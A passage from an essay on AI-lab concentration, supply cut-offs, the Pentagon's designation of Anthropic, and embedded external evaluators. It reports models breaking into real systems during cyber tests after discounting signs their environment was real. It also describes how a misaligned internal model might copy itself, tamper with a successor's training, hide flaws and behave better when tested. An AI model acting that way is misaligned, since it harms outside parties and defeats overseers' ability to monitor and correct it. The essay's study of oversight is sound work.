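These studies mostly measure answers to test questions, and some of the shared errors may come from badly written questions. A shared mistake about Colombian law also doesn't prove that two models will miss the same medical emergency. Still, an integrator shouldn't assume that a model from a second laboratory is an independent check on a model from the first. Regulators have a similar problem, because the models in a market with three suppliers may be more alike than they expect.

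### One repair can also reach every product

The best counterargument is that shared faults are easier to fix. Suppose a fault in one model causes products built on it to give 500 dangerous replies a day. If the laboratory finds and repairs the fault in three days, the total is 1,500. If 1,000 separate faults in small firms' products cause the same 500 replies a day, and each firm takes 60 days to fix its own, the total is 30,000. OpenAI has already made one such central change by altering which high-risk requests its GPT-6.2 models refuse.

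This argument is strong for models that laboratories run themselves, but weaker for downloaded models, because users have to install the new version. A repair at one laboratory also doesn't fix competitors' models, even if they have the same fault for the same reason. And a central change can cause new faults. For example, a model that has become more cautious about medicines might stop helping a nurse check a dose.

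Somebody also has to notice the problem. Disagreement between models is a warning, since a doctor who gets different doses from two models will probably look the dose up. If both models give the same wrong dose, she may be more confident in it. Even when repairs are quick, checks that don't depend on a language model are still needed, such as a published drug database or a clinician's own knowledge.

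### Cutting off a competitor's company

A laboratory can also use its power to suspend customers against one that has broken no safety rule. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding company, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

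Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's product also competed with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Windsurf stayed in business. It offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and users could still reach Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf had lost much of its supply over the planned sale to OpenAI, but that sale fell through, and Cognition bought the company in July. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude within weeks of the cut-off, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

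In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* says that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products.

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor is harder to classify. OpenAI based its doubts about SpaceX on past experience, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), which quotes Reuters. The concern could be sincere, but SpaceX is also a competitor. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the decision on 28 August 2026 and would end supply on 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, much longer than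 Windsurf had.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory's refusal is about safety or competition, and sometimes it may be about both. Laboratories could help by giving written reasons, allowing an appeal to someone outside the laboratory, and giving longer notice when nobody is in immediate danger.

Competition among laboratories is currently the main protection against this kind of abuse. It meant that Windsurf could turn to Gemini, but it also means that the maker of an unsafe product can turn to another supplier. If the laboratories agreed to refuse one another's banned customers, they would enforce safety rules much better, but a customer banned unfairly by one laboratory would be unable to switch to another. Such an agreement would need an independent body to review the bans.

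### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

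The negotiations failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label bars the military from using Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. By 9 March 2026 Anthropic had said it would sue (Drew, 2026, *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump’s DoD*).

The designation also affects integrators that had no part in the dispute. A 30-person company might use Claude in the software it sells to airlines and the Air Force for scheduling aircraft repairs. It could keep Claude in the airlines' version, but it would have to rebuild and retest the Air Force's version with another model.

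The Pentagon had used two legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported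 AI regulation.

The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. But they conflict on why the Pentagon acted, and its reason matters to any supplier that wants to criticise government policy while selling to the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon failed to give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, although the majority had found that it received both. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that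 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Can a safety restriction be a security risk?

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and according to Stanciuc's account of the opinion, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. A commander who relies on Claude might therefore find during an operation that Anthropic has decided what the software will do.

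That is a reasonable worry for an army. But trained refusals, updates and the power to withdraw a model are also a laboratory's main ways to stop integrators from building dangerous products. If a powerful customer can treat them as sabotage, a laboratory will hesitate to use them on that customer. The government could have reduced its own risk by buying from another supplier. The designation goes further by also restricting what thousands of contractors can buy for their Pentagon work.

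The majority thought the president and the Secretary of War should balance the competing risks. There is a good democratic case for this, since nobody elected Anthropic, and a laboratory that can forbid surveillance could also forbid a policy that most voters support. However, the limits Anthropic wanted would mainly have protected people who could not join the negotiations, such as Americans whom the military might monitor. Congress could settle the question better than a contract could, because a law would apply to every supplier and citizens could try to change it.

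The government has also used Anthropic directly as a chokepoint. In June 2026, citing national security, it ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. In Anthropic's case, the government did not have to find individual users, because the company could apply the order to all of them. An integrator in Dublin that depended on Fable 5 would have had to find another model, even though it had done nothing wrong and had no vote in American elections.

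### Break-ins during the laboratories' own tests

In 2026 several laboratories lost control of models they were testing. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

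Other laboratories had similar problems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model hub Hugging Face, an incident that NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says "shook the AI field".

Keeping a test off the internet is basic engineering that integrators also have to do when they sandbox an agent. These companies have far more money and expertise than most integrators, so their mistakes are a reason to doubt that safety work is reliable just because a large laboratory does it. In the laboratories' favour, outsiders know about these incidents partly because Anthropic investigated and disclosed its own. A ten-person integrator might never have noticed that its agent had attacked somebody.

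Outside testing creates further risks. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* points out that a test may involve Anthropic's model and another organisation's sandbox or network, which adds another place where something can go wrong. Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside testers traditionally received a finished model shortly before its release, but some now work inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there, and that Anthropic can require redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

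METR published its first major assessment under this arrangement on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the company's use of AI. It took no payment except free use of the models.

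METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers can't fully check these judgments. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster.

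Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But an independent scientist may need those details to find an error in METR's reasoning. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, which partly makes up for this. Otherwise, readers might have thought they were seeing all the important evidence.

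The arrangement also let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who could test only the finished models would have struggled to challenge Anthropic on that point.

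### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
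| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

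In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected records. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

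Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with six people for four months. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, and OpenAI won't confirm it. Apollo can publish the claim itself only if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records.

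The rules for talking to employees may be a more serious limit. NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and is not on a pre-approved list. An employee worried about a manager's decision might not come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

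In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Both criticisms seem fair. All these assessments depend on the laboratories' consent, at least until laws such as the audit requirement in Illinois take effect.

### Models that have no customers

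Even perfect supervision of integrators would not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Such a model has no integrator, usage policy or finished product for an inspector to examine. The laboratory's staff may use it for months to write code, run experiments or help train the next model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers don't want, might run copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and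 a tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

A problem of this kind could still reach integrators later. Suppose an internal model helps write the training tasks for its successor and hides a flaw in them. The laboratory sells the successor a few months later, and thousands of firms build products on it. Each firm can test its own product, but none can inspect the training records that might reveal where the flaw came from. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the flaw harder to find.

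When a laboratory uses its own model, no supplier can set conditions or refuse service. Governments can still intervene. The June order applied within Anthropic because it covered foreign nationals on the company's staff, but it only restricted who could use the models and did not address how the company supervised them.

Concentration makes direct inspection easier, because a regulator could station staff at a handful of laboratories, which would be impossible at thousands of integrators. Those inspectors would need access during training and internal use, and the right to report what they found. Transluce's agreement gives its staff access to at least one internal-only model but restricts reporting, since the complete findings will go only to OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
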